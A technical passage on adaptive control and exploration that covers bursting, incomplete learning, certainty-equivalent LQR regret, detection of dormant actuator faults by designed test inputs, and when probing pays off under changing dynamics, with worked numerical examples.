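Turn-off at least leaves a visible sign, since the agent's variance is large. An agent can also be controlling its system perfectly while its estimate is badly wrong. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a simple case. The real system is

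y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + u(t) + a

where θ is the unknown fraction of the state that carries over to the next step and a is a constant push. The agent's model leaves out a. To hold y at a target y₀, the agent applies u = y₀ − θ̂·y, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ, and after each step it adjusts θ̂ in proportion to its prediction error.

In Åström's example, θ is 1.5, the target is 1 and the push is 0.9. The system can rest at y = 1 with θ̂ = 2.4. The output is then on target and every prediction is correct, but the estimate is too high by 0.9. This error goes undetected because, while y stays at 1, a push of 0.9 has the same effect as adding 0.9 to θ.

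This resting point is stable for a push of 0.9, but with Åström's other settings it becomes unstable when the push exceeds about 0.95. With a push of 1, small deviations from the target alternate in sign and double about every fifteen steps, until the output swings below zero. The extra carry-over in the agent's model would then act downwards, while the real push still acts upwards, so the predictions fail and the estimate falls back towards 1.5. The swings die out, but the output now settles above the target because the lower estimate no longer makes up for the push. The agent's predictions are then too low, so the estimate slowly rises until the output is back at the target and the swings return. Engineers call this pattern bursting. It happens because the output varies too little during the quiet periods to keep the estimate accurate, so the agent gets the data it needs only when the output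 swings.

Noise can cause bursts too, because an adaptive controller feeds sensor noise into its own coefficients. Åström analysed a first-order system whose coefficient fluctuates randomly with intensity r, independently of the other disturbances. The variance of its state is 2/(2 − r) times what it would be with a constant coefficient. That factor is 2 at r = 1 and 20 at r = 1.9, and the variance is infinite from r = 2 upwards.

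Very small disturbances can set up a large burst. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved this for a broad class of estimators that gradually forget old data. For example, suppose a valve has a gain of 1 and an agent applies inputs of only 0.01. If a disturbance of −0.02 accompanies each input, the data fit a gain of −1 perfectly, and the estimator converges to −1. The first input of 5 then produces a prediction error of 10. Smaller disturbances can have the same effect when the inputs are smaller.

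Drift has a similar effect without any disturbance. While the inputs are zero, the true gain can drift from one end of the plausible set to the other, and the estimator is, in Tsakalis's word, "blind" to it. When a large input returns, the error appears all at once, and in the worst case it is roughly the size of that input times the width of the plausible set. This worst case doesn't depend on the speed of the drift, because a slower drift only needs a longer quiet period to cover the same distance. A common remedy is a dead zone, which makes the estimator ignore errors small enough to be noise. It gives some protection when the parameters are constant, but Tsakalis showed that it can't guarantee small peak errors when the parameters drift.

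### Incomplete learning

A burst at least gives the agent a chance to correct its estimate. In incomplete learning, the estimate settles on a wrong value and nothing in ordinary operation corrects it.

For a time, simulations suggested that learning under certainty-equivalent control would not stall. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, found that the rule converged to the ideal one in a linear model with two unknown parameters. They couldn't confirm that the individual parameter estimates converged, and any convergence was very slow. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, then found a counterexample. As Keskin and Zeevi (2017) explain in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, the agent in this counterexample must choose inputs from a closed and bounded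 range, and with positive probability the inputs become stuck at the edge of that range.

Keskin and Zeevi showed that the problem doesn't depend on edges. In their main example, the agent applies an input x and observes θ·x plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5, and an agent that knew this would apply θ − 1 = 1.5. The agent starts with an input of 1, then after each observation it estimates θ by least squares and applies the estimate minus 1. If the estimate is ever exactly 1, the next input is zero, which reveals nothing about θ, so the estimate never changes again.

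The agent's estimate can get stuck at 1 without landing there by chance. After the first observation, the estimate is below 1 with a probability of about 31%. Further data then pull it up towards 2.5, but as it approaches 1, the inputs shrink and learning stops. Some runs jump past 1, but in 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 steps, 20% of the estimates converged to 1, and the same runs were still there after 30,000 steps.

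The general result applies when

- the response is θ·x plus normally distributed noise, and θ is constant and could be any real number;
- the input rule is a smooth, steadily increasing or decreasing function of the estimate, with a slope bounded above and away from zero;
- the true θ differs from the uninformative estimate, the one that leads to an input of zero.

Under these conditions the estimate converges to the uninformative value with positive probability, and otherwise to the truth. The agent learns θ if the sum of the squared inputs grows without limit, and gets stuck if the sum stays finite. Even without probing, the agent learns the truth with probability 1 if it knows enough to exclude the uninformative value from its plausible set.

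Keskin and Zeevi apply the same model to pricing. Suppose demand at price p averages k·p^(−θ), where k is known and θ, the price elasticity, is not. Each item costs 0.5 to make. The most profitable price is 0.5·θ/(θ − 1), so a seller who believes θ is 2 charges exactly 1. At that price demand averages k whatever θ is, so the seller can't use sales figures to correct the belief. If θ is really 4, the best price is 0.67 and the seller gives up about 40% of the available profit.

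When demand is a straight line with unknown height and slope, the seller can get stuck at many different prices. The seller learns nothing new about the slope by charging the average of all past prices. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulations of this case, the ideal price was 1.1, but the price settled at different wrong values in different runs.

### False models that predict correctly

Learning is generally incomplete because a false model can correctly predict the results of the actions it recommends. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied an agent that considers a finite set of models, each with its own fixed control rule. At every step, the agent follows the rule for the model with the highest likelihood. They proved that the chosen model converges to one whose predictions match the real system as long as the agent uses that model's rule, but it may not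 be the true model.

A small linear example shows what this can cost. Let the cost of each step be y² + u², and suppose the agent considers just two models:

true: y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + e(t)

false: y(t+1) = 0.76·y(t) + 0.20·u(t) + e(t)

The best rule for the false model is u = −0.3·y. Under that rule, both models predict that 70% of the deviation will carry over to the next step. If early data fit the false model better, the agent adopts its rule, and from then on every observation is equally likely under both models. The average cost is 2.14σ² per step, compared with 1.62σ² for the best rule for the real system, u = −0.62·y. The false model also predicts this higher cost correctly, so the agent has no evidence that a better rule exists. Adding 1 to the input just once would separate the models, because it moves the next state by 1 in reality and by 0.2 according to the false model.

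Errors in the agent's parameter estimates sometimes do no harm. If inputs carry no penalty and the agent only has to keep y near zero, the best input is −(a/b)·y, where a is the carry-over and b the gain. Only the ratio matters, so if both parameters are 1, an agent that believes both are 2 still chooses the best input. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) recount a 1985 proof that one adaptive regulator converges to the right rule even though its estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. The error would matter if the target moved. To raise y from 0 to 10, the same agent would apply an input of 5, and y would reach only 5.

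Incomplete learning is not always a mistake. As Keskin and Zeevi recount, the economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an optimal planner that discounts future rewards can, with positive probability, fail to identify the best option, because exploring further can lose more reward than the information is worth.

### When ordinary operation is enough

In the running example, certainty-equivalent control has neither of these problems once the estimate is roughly right. Noise disturbs the water level at every step, the agent corrects it with an input of about σ/b, and each correction gives the agent information about b. The squared relative error in the estimate falls roughly as 1/t, and so does the extra cost per step, measured in units of σ². The total regret therefore grows logarithmically with the running time, reaching only about 9σ² over 10,000 steps. *Logarithmic Regret for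 Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) studies this *logarithmic regret* in linear systems with quadratic costs.

The extra cost is small because errors near the optimum have little effect. If the true gain is 1, an estimate of 1.1 raises the average cost 0.8% above the minimum, and an estimate of 1.2 raises it 2.9%. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves more generally that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the extra cost of treating the estimate as the truth grows with the square of the estimation error. It proves a similar result for when the agent can measure the state only partially and with noise.

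The theorem by Mania and colleagues applies only when the error is small enough. In the running example, an estimate of 0.6 raises the cost by 80%, and at 0.5 or below the controller no longer stabilises the system. They point out that no single threshold works for all systems, because a system with a tiny gain is arbitrarily close to one with zero gain, which the agent may be unable to stabilise. They compare their result with an earlier robust controller by Sarah Dean and colleagues, designed to work for every model in the plausible set. The robust controller tolerates much larger errors, but its extra cost is proportional to the error rather than to its square. An agent with a poor estimate therefore has a reason to start with robust control and switch to certainty equivalence later.

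Learning becomes harder when both the carry-over a and the gain b are unknown. An agent that always applies u = −k·y can learn only the combination a − b·k. If it raises its estimate of b by δ and its estimate of a by k·δ, its predictions stay the same. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) used this ambiguity to prove a limit on what any algorithm can achieve on this control problem, known as the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The alternative models have different best rules, so an agent with low regret must be able to tell them apart, which requires departing from the rule that looks best.

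A short calculation gives the amount of probing noise that minimizes regret. Suppose the agent adds random noise of variance s to its inputs for T steps. Up to constants, the noise adds T·s to the regret. It also reduces the squared error in the hidden direction to about 1/(T·s), and the mistakes caused by this remaining error add 1/s over T steps. The sum T·s + 1/s is smallest when s = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T. For 10,000 steps, the best noise variance is 0.01 and each term is about 100. The same calculation for the robust controller gives regret of order T^(2/3), or about 460.

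Mania and colleagues obtained the √T rate by letting the variance of the noise decay as 1/√t. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate across all such systems. They also proved that a simple method has the best possible dependence on the number of inputs and states. The method treats the current estimate as true, adds random noise and re-estimates the model each time the amount of data doubles. They call this exploration naive because the noise is not directed at what the agent still needs to know. It works because the agent can already learn most combinations of parameters from the system's own disturbances and needs the added noise only for the rest.

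This is a special property of linear systems with quadratic costs. Simchowitz and Foster note that in general reinforcement learning problems, the time needed for this kind of random exploration can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### What a change in the rules removes

The favourable and unfavourable results don't contradict each other, because the favourable ones rest on several assumptions that a change can undermine.

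| Assumption | In the running example | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| The first controller stabilises the system | The estimate has the right sign and is more than half the true gain | Fails if the gain reverses or becomes at least twice the estimate |
| The initial error is small | A 10% error costs about 1% | May fail without the agent knowing, since its variance is still small |
| The parameters are fixed | All the data describe the same b | Fails at the change, but may hold again afterwards |
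| Noise keeps the data varied | Disturbances force corrections of about σ/b | Disturbances usually continue, but planned exploration noise may have faded |
| There are no hard limits | A large deviation is only a large cost | Never held for an agent with a safety limit |

The confident agent whose gain flipped from 1 to −1 shows how much depends on the last assumption. Starting from 2σ, its level reaches 21.6σ after three steps. By then, data from its failed corrections have moved its gain estimate to −0.33. The sign is right but the size is too small, so the agent overcorrects and sends the level to −44σ. That large movement brings the estimate to −0.96, and the next input returns the level to 2σ.

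This agent recovered in five steps without planning any probes. The episode added about 2,500σ² to the regret, or 0.0025σ² per step over a million steps, so passive learning handled the reversal well as measured by long-run regret. But the level went more than four times as far as the limit allows, and the real tank would have overflowed one step before the agent had a usable estimate.

When ordinary operation barely reveals a change, the agent has the opposite problem and recovers very slowly. Suppose the agent can learn some combination of parameters only from its exploration noise, whose variance began at σ² and has decayed as 1/√t. If the combination changes after 10,000 steps and the agent still weights all its data equally, the new data take another 30,000 steps to carry as much weight as the old. Until then, the agent's estimate stays closer to the old value.

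A changing system does not always free an agent from a false estimate. Keskin and Zeevi tested this by letting the true θ in their example repeatedly rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back. In 20% of runs, the estimates still converged to the uninformative value, 1. When θ followed a random walk, the share rose to about 45%. An agent whose inputs are close to zero sees almost no effect of θ, so it can barely detect changes in θ. Change helped only when θ moved steadily away from the uninformative value, because the signal then grew stronger before the inputs could vanish. In one such case, the estimates followed θ in over 96% of runs.

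Keskin and Zeevi also offer a remedy without deliberate probes. The agent holds each input constant until it has collected a set amount of information, then re-estimates θ from that period alone. The closer an input is to zero, the longer the agent holds it. This rules out convergence to the uninformative value in their case with constant θ and in many cases where θ changes. With θ fixed at 2.5, more than 95% of the runs ended with an error below 5%. But with the settings they used, the agent would have to hold an input of 0.1 for about 300,000 steps, which is of little use if it must respond soon after a change.

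### Targeted exploration

Naive exploration spreads its effort over all the parameters, including ones that hardly affect control. An agent might manage two tanks, the one from the running example and a second that leaks, losing half of any deviation at each step by itself. With both valves shut, the level in the first tank would wander without limit, but the second tank's control cost would be only a third above the minimum. Equal noise on both valves would use half the disturbance to learn the second valve's gain, which the agent barely needs to know. Targeted exploration concentrates on the parameters whose uncertainty most harms control.

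Umenberger and Schön (2019), in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control*, designed a method of this kind for cases where the uncertainty is too large for certainty equivalence to be safe. Past data define a plausible set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. The set is narrow for parameter combinations that the data determine well and wide for the others. Some robust methods reduce the set to one or two numbers, such as the largest possible error, but Umenberger and Schön keep its full shape so that the controller can account for which uncertainties matter.

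Their agent divides the run into two periods and uses a different controller in each. It chooses the first controller to minimise the predicted total cost of both periods, taking into account how much the first period's data will shrink the plausible set. It therefore accepts a higher cost in the first period if it predicts that the information will lower the second period's cost by more. It calculates costs for the most likely model, as certainty equivalence does, but each controller must stabilise every model in the plausible set at the time. The stability test is stricter than necessary, so the method may reject some controllers that would have worked.

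The designer can also specify the test signal in advance. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) use a sum of sine waves with chosen frequencies and optimise the amplitudes to minimise the energy the experiment uses. Before the experiment, they use the frequencies and amplitudes to calculate the least information it will provide and so the most uncertainty that can remain. They design the later controller at the same time, as a formula that takes the agent's new estimates. In a simulated system that is hard to learn, this worked better than common random exploration. The guarantees hold with high probability, assume that the system doesn't change during the experiment, and use error bounds that are exact only for very long experiments.

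Targeted exploration also depends on the plausible set containing the true system. If the agent computed the set from data collected before a change, the true system may lie outside it. A controller that stabilises every model in the set can then fail to stabilise the true system, and the agent may concentrate its exploration on parameters that were uncertain before the change while ignoring the one that changed.

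## Detecting a change that normal operation does not show

Suppose the tank has a reserve valve, which the agent uses only when the main valve can't cope. The water level then follows

y(t+1) = y(t) + b₁·u₁(t) + b₂·u₂(t) + e(t)

where b₁ and u₁ are the gain and input of the main valve, and b₂ and u₂ are those of the reserve. In normal operation u₂ is zero. If rust reduces b₂ from 1 to 0.35, the agent has four separate tasks. It has to notice that something has changed, find out which valve is at fault, measure how much of that valve's effect is left, and adjust its control to suit.

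Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. An alarm may not show which valve has failed, and an agent that knows only which valve has failed still can't tell how much further to open it. Even an exact estimate of b₂ won't help if the valve can't open wide enough to make up for the loss.

### Watching for a change

An agent can look for a change passively by checking which of two models better fits each new observation. Take the main valve, and suppose that its gain may have flipped from 1 to −1. If an input u moves the level by z, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the flipped gain and the original one is −2·u·z/σ², which is positive when the flipped gain fits better. The agent keeps a running total W,

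new W = max(0, W − 2·u·z/σ²)

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long healthy record from outweighing recent evidence. Statisticians call this the CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum.

A higher threshold h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. A bound proved in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) implies that, with one suspected change, the probability of a false alarm within m steps is at most m·e^(−h). A threshold of 13.8 therefore keeps this probability to 1% over 10,000 steps. After the flip, each observation adds 2u²/σ² to W on average, so inputs of about σ trigger the alarm in about seven steps. Cutting the false-alarm probability to 0.01% raises the threshold to 18.4 and adds only about two steps. Gopalan and colleagues also proved that, with any method, when false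 alarms must be rare, the average delay grows at least in proportion to log(1/α)/D, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability and D is the average evidence per step from the most informative action.

Input size affects the delay much more. With inputs of σ/10, the first alarm would take about 700 steps instead of seven. A severe fault in a valve the agent is using can trigger the alarm sooner, because failed corrections lead to larger inputs. If the level starts at σ and we ignore the noise, the agent's next three corrections have sizes σ, 2σ and 4σ, which add 2, 8 and 32 to W. The alarm comes after the third correction, when the level is 8σ, one step before it would pass the limit.

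### Changes that leave no trace

Passive detection does not work for the reserve valve. While u₂ is zero, b₂ drops out of the equation, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and W stays at 0 however many steps pass. No other statistic can detect the change from these data, because they have the same distribution before and after it.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call this dormant drift. Suppose mechanism i changes at time τ, and the agent learns at a later time R that it has a new task. The change is dormant under the current policy if, for every time T from τ to R − 1,

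P(data up to T | no change) = P(data up to T | mechanism i has changed)

Normal operation cannot reveal a change if the policy never reaches a combination of state and action in which the change would make a difference. The main example is an unused actuator, an actuator being the part of a machine that carries out a command. If a fault multiplies the command to one robot joint by 0.35, and the policy always sends that joint a command of zero, the joint still receives zero. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities, and the fault changes none of these factors. The fault could still matter later, because the robot may need the joint for its next task.

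Dormant drift is an extreme case of the loss of excitation that feedback can cause. Heirung and Mesbah, in *Perspectives on Stochastic Predictive Control with Autonomous Model Adaptation*, warn that a feedback controller can mask the consequences of a fault, which may let the fault grow worse. Waiting longer or using a better statistic may still reveal a fault that is only masked, but detecting a dormant fault requires a different input.

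### Designing a test signal

Active fault diagnosis is the branch of engineering that designs such inputs. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, compare it to tapping the brakes to expose a hidden fault. They give a simple pair of models with two states and two inputs. The first input works equally well in both models, and the second state follows

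healthy: x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

faulty: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·u(t) + w(t)

where w is noise. If the second input is always zero, the models make identical predictions whatever the first input does. Kong and colleagues measure how well an input sequence distinguishes the true model from its closest rival by the average squared gap between their predictions, relative to the uncertainty. If the state is measured exactly and the noise has variance σ², this comes to u²/(4σ²) here, which is zero when u is zero.

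To see how large u must be, suppose first that w always lies between −d and d. The healthy system then moves by between u − d and u + d, and the faulty one by between 0.5u − d and 0.5u + d. If u exceeds 4d, these ranges don't overlap, so one test is certain to rule out one of the models. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) defines a *separating input* as an input sequence for which no two models can produce the same output. *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles* (2017) searches for the separating input that minimizes a chosen objective within the system's limits.

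If the valve can't deliver more than 4d, repeating the test can't guarantee an answer, because the noise could put every result in the overlap. Repetition still helps if the noise is random. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an input of 2σ, one test leaves a 31% chance of choosing the wrong model, but sixteen tests reduce it to about 2%. The agent can alternate positive and negative inputs so that a healthy system doesn't move steadily away from its target.

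The agent should also be prepared for every model on its list to be wrong. Kong and colleagues use a statistical test to reject models whose prediction errors are implausible. If the test rejects every model, their method resets them all to equal probability instead of favoring the least bad one.

Designed inputs also help detect small faults that aren't strictly dormant. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, simulated a chain of six masses and springs that was already vibrating under a changing load. One spring lost 0.5% of its stiffness, and the detector didn't know which. They capped the power of the added input and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With the fault starting at sample 150 of 800, passive monitoring detected it in 15% of runs. Detection rose to 68% when the controller added an input, replanned at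 every step, that made the hardest fault to detect on its list as visible as possible. Knowing which spring to test would have raised it to 88%. When the spring lost 5% of its stiffness, both methods detected every fault, but passive monitoring took 97 samples on average, compared with 24 for the designed input.

### From a test result to a decision

Nguyen and Huynh combine all four tasks in one procedure. They assume that at most one actuator has changed and that it has weakened without reversing direction. The agent has a library of short test movements, each aimed at one actuator, and must finish testing before it learns its next task.

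To choose a test, the agent assigns a probability to each possible fault location and to there being no fault. For each test, it calculates how much the result should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, and divides this by the loss from running the test. It runs the test with the highest ratio. A test of an actuator that few tasks need can therefore rank below a test of a critical actuator, even if testing the critical one causes more loss.

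For each test, models of the system predict how a healthy actuator would respond and how one with a reference fault would respond. In most of the experiments, the reference fault left the actuator with 35% of its strength. The difference between the two predictions is the fault's signature. The test's score measures how far the actual response departs from the healthy prediction in the direction of the signature.

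Suppose the agent tests the reserve valve with an input of 4, in units where σ is 1. A healthy valve should move the level by 4 and the reference fault by 1.4, so the signature is −2.6. If the level moves by 1.8, it falls 2.2 short of the healthy prediction, and the score is 2.2. This is 85% of the reference fault's shortfall, which suggests that the valve has 45% of its strength left. Noise gives this single-step estimate a standard error of 25 percentage points.

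The agent updates its estimate of the fault's location by sorting the score into one of a few bins, usually five, and applying Bayes' rule. The probability of each bin for each fault location comes from earlier calibration runs. If a score in a given bin occurs in 60% of tests on a faulty valve and 10% of tests when nothing is wrong, it multiplies the odds of a fault in that valve by six, which raises a probability of 20% to 60%.

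The exact score also updates the estimate of severity, measured as the actuator's remaining strength, but only when the score's bin is more likely under a fault in the tested actuator than under no fault. This condition keeps random variation in a healthy actuator from producing a confident estimate of damage. The severity estimate does not affect the location belief, the choice of tests or the time of the alarm, so an error in the severity model can't affect the diagnosis.

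After an alarm, the agent may run a few more tests, called recovery probes, to refine its estimate of the weak actuator's remaining strength before the new task arrives. It then multiplies its commands to that actuator by m/(m² + P), the same formula the cautious controller uses, where m and P are the mean and variance of its belief about the remaining strength. If the remaining strength is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the factor is 2, whereas a known strength of 0.4 would call for 2.5. The agent runs recovery probes on the actuators where uncertainty about strength matters most for future tasks, relative to the burden of testing.

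**Deploying or falling back.** For each possible task, the agent predicts the mean μ and standard deviation s of the return, a score for how well it will do the task. It then computes a lower bound

L = μ − s·√((1 − α)/α)

If the predictions are well calibrated, the return falls below L with probability at most α. With α = 10%, L is three standard deviations below the mean predicted return. The agent uses its corrected policy if L reaches a required level, and otherwise uses a fallback policy. In the main experiments the required level was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A mean predicted return of 0.94 would pass with a standard deviation of 0.02 (L = 0.88) but not with one of 0.04 (L = 0.82).

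### Results and failures in simulation

The main experiments used six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Before the new task, each robot used a single actuator. In 80% of trials, one of its other actuators lost 65% of its strength. Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven other ways of choosing tests, including random choice, a fixed schedule, and a version of the method by Gopalan and colleagues. The table shows the share of faults detected and the return, with the best of the seven chosen separately for each column.

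| Robot | Unused actuators | Detected, new method | Detected, best other | Return, new method | Return, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

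The Humanoid robot could run one test every five rounds, so on average about five tests fitted between the fault and the new task, too few to try each of its 16 unused actuators even once. Its return stayed high anyway, probably because each future task was built around a single actuator and so rarely involved the faulty one. On Hopper, by contrast, several methods detected nearly every fault, but the new method had a clearly higher return. The other methods discarded the size of the test response and started the recovery stage with only a vague idea of the fault's severity.

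At most 10% of returns were supposed to fall below their lower bound. On four MuJoCo robots, 15.4% did, which was still the lowest rate of the eight methods. On two versions of a simulated walking robot, with faults of a severity absent from the calibration data, 26.7% did, even though the agent chose the fallback for 64% of tasks. Without the gate, the agent chose the fallback for only 15% of tasks, and 29.3% of returns fell below their bound.

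Further experiments covered other simulated systems, including small industrial plants, a power grid, highway driving and inventory control. The method had little or no advantage for mild faults, whose effects were close in size to the noise. On a battery system, the response to a test wasn't proportional to the loss of strength, so the severity estimates were confident but biased. On the power grid, some corrections required the generators to change output faster than they could, because the return bound didn't account for that limit. In inventory control, the method wrongly classified 4% to 8% of supply contracts as ready, compared with about 1% or less for the best alternative. The researchers also calibrated on one severity and tested on others in four MuJoCo robots. The method usually improved performance on tasks that needed the faulty actuator, but its overall regret was worse than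 that of the best alternative at every severity.

An agent with a hard safety limit faces a further problem. Each test in the MuJoCo experiments started from a saved state, so a bad test couldn't leave the robot in a dangerous position. An agent in a single continuous run doesn't have that protection. The lower bound applies only to performance on the new task, so it doesn't protect the system during the tests.

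### Scheduling tests before there is a reason

A dormant fault produces no symptoms, so the agent has to test parts that seem healthy. The same need arises in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. Standard bandit algorithms try apparently poor options less and less often, with the number of trials growing only as the logarithm of time. This works well when the average rewards are fixed. If they can change abruptly, the agent will soon notice when the option it usually chooses gets worse, but it may miss when one it rarely tries gets better.

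Suppose the agent has tried a poor option 10·ln(t) times by step t. At step 10,000 the option improves, and the agent needs ten new samples to notice. On the same schedule, it won't have them until about step 27,000. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) argues more generally that a change detector may need only about log T samples in a run of T steps, but that without forced exploration, collecting them can take time proportional to T. If the agent instead tried the option once every hundred steps regardless of past results, it would have ten samples within a thousand steps. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) adds uniform sampling of all options for this reason.

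*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that some algorithms force exploration at random with a constant probability, while others follow a fixed schedule. To limit regret, designers typically set the total number of forced trials at around √(A·C·T), for A options and C changes in T steps. With ten options and five changes in 100,000 steps, this gives about 2,200 forced trials, or 2% of the run. Setting the number this way requires knowing how often changes occur. Forced exploration may be unnecessary if rewards can only fall or if all options change at the same moment, since in the second case the option in use reveals the change.

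A fixed schedule still wastes tests on the wrong parts once a change has begun to show. Gopalan and colleagues studied an agent that monitors many places but can measure only one at a time. Their method measures a random place in a small fraction of steps and uses these data to estimate which change is most likely. In the remaining steps, it takes the measurement that would best reveal that change. They simulated a change at one of 10 or 25 places and compared the average detection delays.

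| Number of places | Agent that knows where to look | Their method | Random measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 306 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 764 |

The method also came close to the shortest possible detection delay in a test with recorded sounds from four industrial machines, one of which developed a fault. The method's guarantee assumes that at least one available measurement can reveal each possible change. Listening to a machine does not affect its operation, whereas testing an unused valve changes the state of the tank.

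### The cost of testing a healthy system

Most routine tests will find nothing wrong, so the usual objection is that they disturb a healthy system for no benefit. Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* that test inputs can worsen tracking and threaten safety limits.

Good design can make the disturbance small. If the agent tests the reserve valve with an input of 2σ once every hundred steps and corrects the level at the next step, the average cost rises by only 4%. A better test also applies −2σ to the main valve at the same time. If both gains are 1, the inputs cancel and the level doesn't move. If the reserve valve has only 35% of its strength, the level falls by 1.3σ. This test is exactly as informative as the first and adds no deviation in a healthy system. Strengthening the test helps less as it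 gets larger. When Nguyen and Huynh increased the strength of their test pulses from 0.10 to 0.25, the return on tasks affected by the fault rose from 0.889 to 0.925, but a further increase to 0.35 raised it only to 0.926.

The agent can also choose when to test. Daniels and colleagues give uncertainty a large weight in the controller's objective when the plausible set is large and reduce the weight as the set shrinks, so the test inputs fade once the agent has a good model. In their simulations, this detected a mild fault in 99.2% of runs, compared with 84.2% for passive monitoring. Passive monitoring was slightly faster for a severe fault, because the fault itself produced large movements. However, fading can miss dormant faults. If a part the agent isn't using changes after the inputs have faded, the plausible set stays small and testing doesn't resume. Daniels and colleagues note that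 the designer can keep the weight above zero, which amounts to permanent routine testing. For bandits, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, designed a schedule of decreasing forced exploration that can be set without knowing the number of changes in advance. It generally had lower regret than uniform exploration in their simulations.

A test can also be risky if it does find a fault. In the two-valve test, a dead reserve valve would let the level fall by 2σ and a reversed one by 4σ. Both drops are harmless near the middle of the tank, but at −7σ the reversed valve would take the level past the limit. The agent should therefore test only when the worst fault it considers plausible would keep the level within the limit, even though a healthy valve would cause no movement. Daniels and colleagues apply this principle by fixing a set of models of possible faults in advance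 and allowing only test inputs that keep the system within its limits under every model. If the data show that the true fault lies outside that set, the guarantee no longer applies, and they recommend shutting the system down immediately.

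## How long the new rules last and what probing is worth

An agent gives up some reward when it probes and makes up the loss later by choosing better actions. If the rules change again too soon, it never makes up the loss. The value of a probe therefore depends on how long the new rules last, how much the information improves the agent's actions, and how many decisions remain.

### When a probe pays for itself

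Suppose a probe costs 5 and reveals the current rules exactly. Knowing them saves the agent 1 at every later step until the rules next change. At the start of each of those steps, including the first, the rules change with probability p and the knowledge becomes worthless. The knowledge is still good after k steps with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected saving is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p

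If p is 0.1, the expected saving is 9 and the agent has a net gain of 4. If p is 0.5, the expected saving is 1 and the agent has a net loss of 4. The probe breaks even at p = 1/6. If changes came at the end of each step, the first saving would be certain, so the expected savings would be 10 and 2, and the probe would break even at p = 1/5.

This assumes the run never ends. With p = 0.1, a probe in a finite run is worthwhile only if at least eight steps remain. An agent that values each step 5% less than the last would put the saving at 5.9 instead of 9, barely enough to justify the probe. The saving of 1 per step is also an average over what the probe might reveal. If there is an even chance that the old action is still the best one, the probe has to save 2 per step when it isn't.

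Suppose the agent notices every change and can probe again each time. It then gives up an average of 5p per step to probe, which is 0.05 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 0.1. Faster change calls for more probing until p reaches 1/6, where the average is 0.83. Beyond that, the agent should not probe at all, because no probe would gain back what the agent gives up for it. Keller and Rady, in *Market Experimentation in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly*, found a similar pattern for two competing firms that can learn how customers see their products by charging different prices. The firms are most likely to experiment when the market changes fairly often, but not too often.

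### A seller facing changing demand

The switch from heavy probing to little or none can be just as abrupt when the agent can choose the size of its probes. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, studied a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random and who can't observe the switches directly. They found two regimes. In one, the seller experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, the seller experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes trapped in part of the range of possible actions. The discount rate and the switching rates determine which regime applies, and a tiny change in either can move the seller from one to the other.

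To see how the trap works, suppose a seller has no production costs, and average sales at price x are 15 − 2x if demand is steep and 7.5 − 0.5x if it is flat. The best price is 3.75 when demand is steep and 7.5 when it is flat. At a price of 5, both demand curves predict average sales of 5, so the seller learns nothing about which one applies.

A seller who looks only at immediate profit charges 4.5 when the two curves seem equally likely, and exactly 5 when the probability of the steep curve is one third. If demand switches equally often in both directions, the seller's belief drifts back towards one half when there is no new data. Sales that point to the flat curve push the price up towards 5, but the seller learns less from sales as the price gets closer to 5, and the expected switching keeps pulling the belief back. Random switching therefore keeps the belief from freezing, which could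 happen in Keskin and Zeevi's pricing example with fixed demand. But a seller who adjusts the price continuously still never charges more than 5, even during long periods when 7.5 would be best, and so never tries the prices between 5 and 7.5, which make up two thirds of the useful range.

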